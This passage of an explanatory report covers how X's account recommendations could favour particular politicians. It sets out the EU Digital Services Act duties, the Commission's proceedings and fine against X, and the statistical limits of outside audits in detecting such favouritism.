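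In November 2025, X also launched "About this Account", a feature that shows where an account is based. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that some accounts supporting Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, including some with thousands of followers, turned out to be based abroad. There was no evidence linking these accounts to foreign governments (Fortune, 2025). The launch had problems, and X promised to make the feature more accurate. Even an accurate location can't show whether an account belongs to a coordinated campaign, though it can reveal a misleading identity.

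### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to label advertisements and to explain, in plain language, the main factors that determine their recommendations and why some matter more than others. It does not require them to suggest all accounts equally. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, which is why X offers unpersonalized account suggestions there.

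These large platforms must assess the risks their services pose, including risks to elections, at least once a year, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts. Independent auditors check each year whether the platforms comply. A platform that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

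The law also lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommendation system works. Approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. The data could include records of which accounts a platform suggested, to whom and how often. Public descriptions of these systems usually mention only general factors such as shared contacts or popularity, so they would not reveal a temporary boost for one politician.

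The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025, it asked the company for internal documents about its recommendation system and ordered it to preserve records of future changes. Such records could provide the evidence of intent that outside tests lack. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, failing to provide a proper advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine was not for favouring particular accounts. The following month, the Commission extended its investigation to cover X's recommendation systems more fully, including a planned switch to a system based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI.

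### What an outside audit can detect

An audit can detect strong favouritism by comparing how often a platform suggests similar accounts. Researchers could create many new test accounts with the same stated interests, then count the suggestions for two politicians with similar follower counts and activity. If the platform suggests one to 30% of new users and the other to 20%, the audit needs about 290 test accounts for each politician to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Wall Street Journal used 14 accounts and Fortune used 12, which is enough to notice something very common but not a gap of this size.

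Repeated tests can also show when suggestions change. If one politician's share doubles overnight while their follower count and activity stay the same, the platform has probably changed something. But the same observation can have an innocent explanation:

| What outsiders observe | Explanation without political intent | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| New users see the owner's account first | It has the most followers | A rule that names the account |
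| One party's accounts suddenly gain views | A major news event | An instruction to promote that party |
| Users cannot follow a candidate | An automatic limit on bursts of follows | A block aimed at that candidate |
| One side's accounts disappear from suggestions | A faulty spam filter | Messages ordering their removal |

Steering aimed at a small group is much harder to find. Suppose a platform promotes a candidate only to one user in 1,000, chosen by location and past behaviour. Even if 290 test accounts were a random sample of users, there would be a 75% chance that none belonged to the targeted group. New test accounts are even less likely to belong to it, because they have little past behaviour.

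Volunteers who share what they see on their own accounts can provide more realistic data, but they may differ from other users, and their data cannot show what the platform would have suggested under different rules. Better access to data would show more of what a platform suggested, but to establish that someone steered the suggestions on purpose, investigators would usually also need the code, its history of changes or the instructions employees received.
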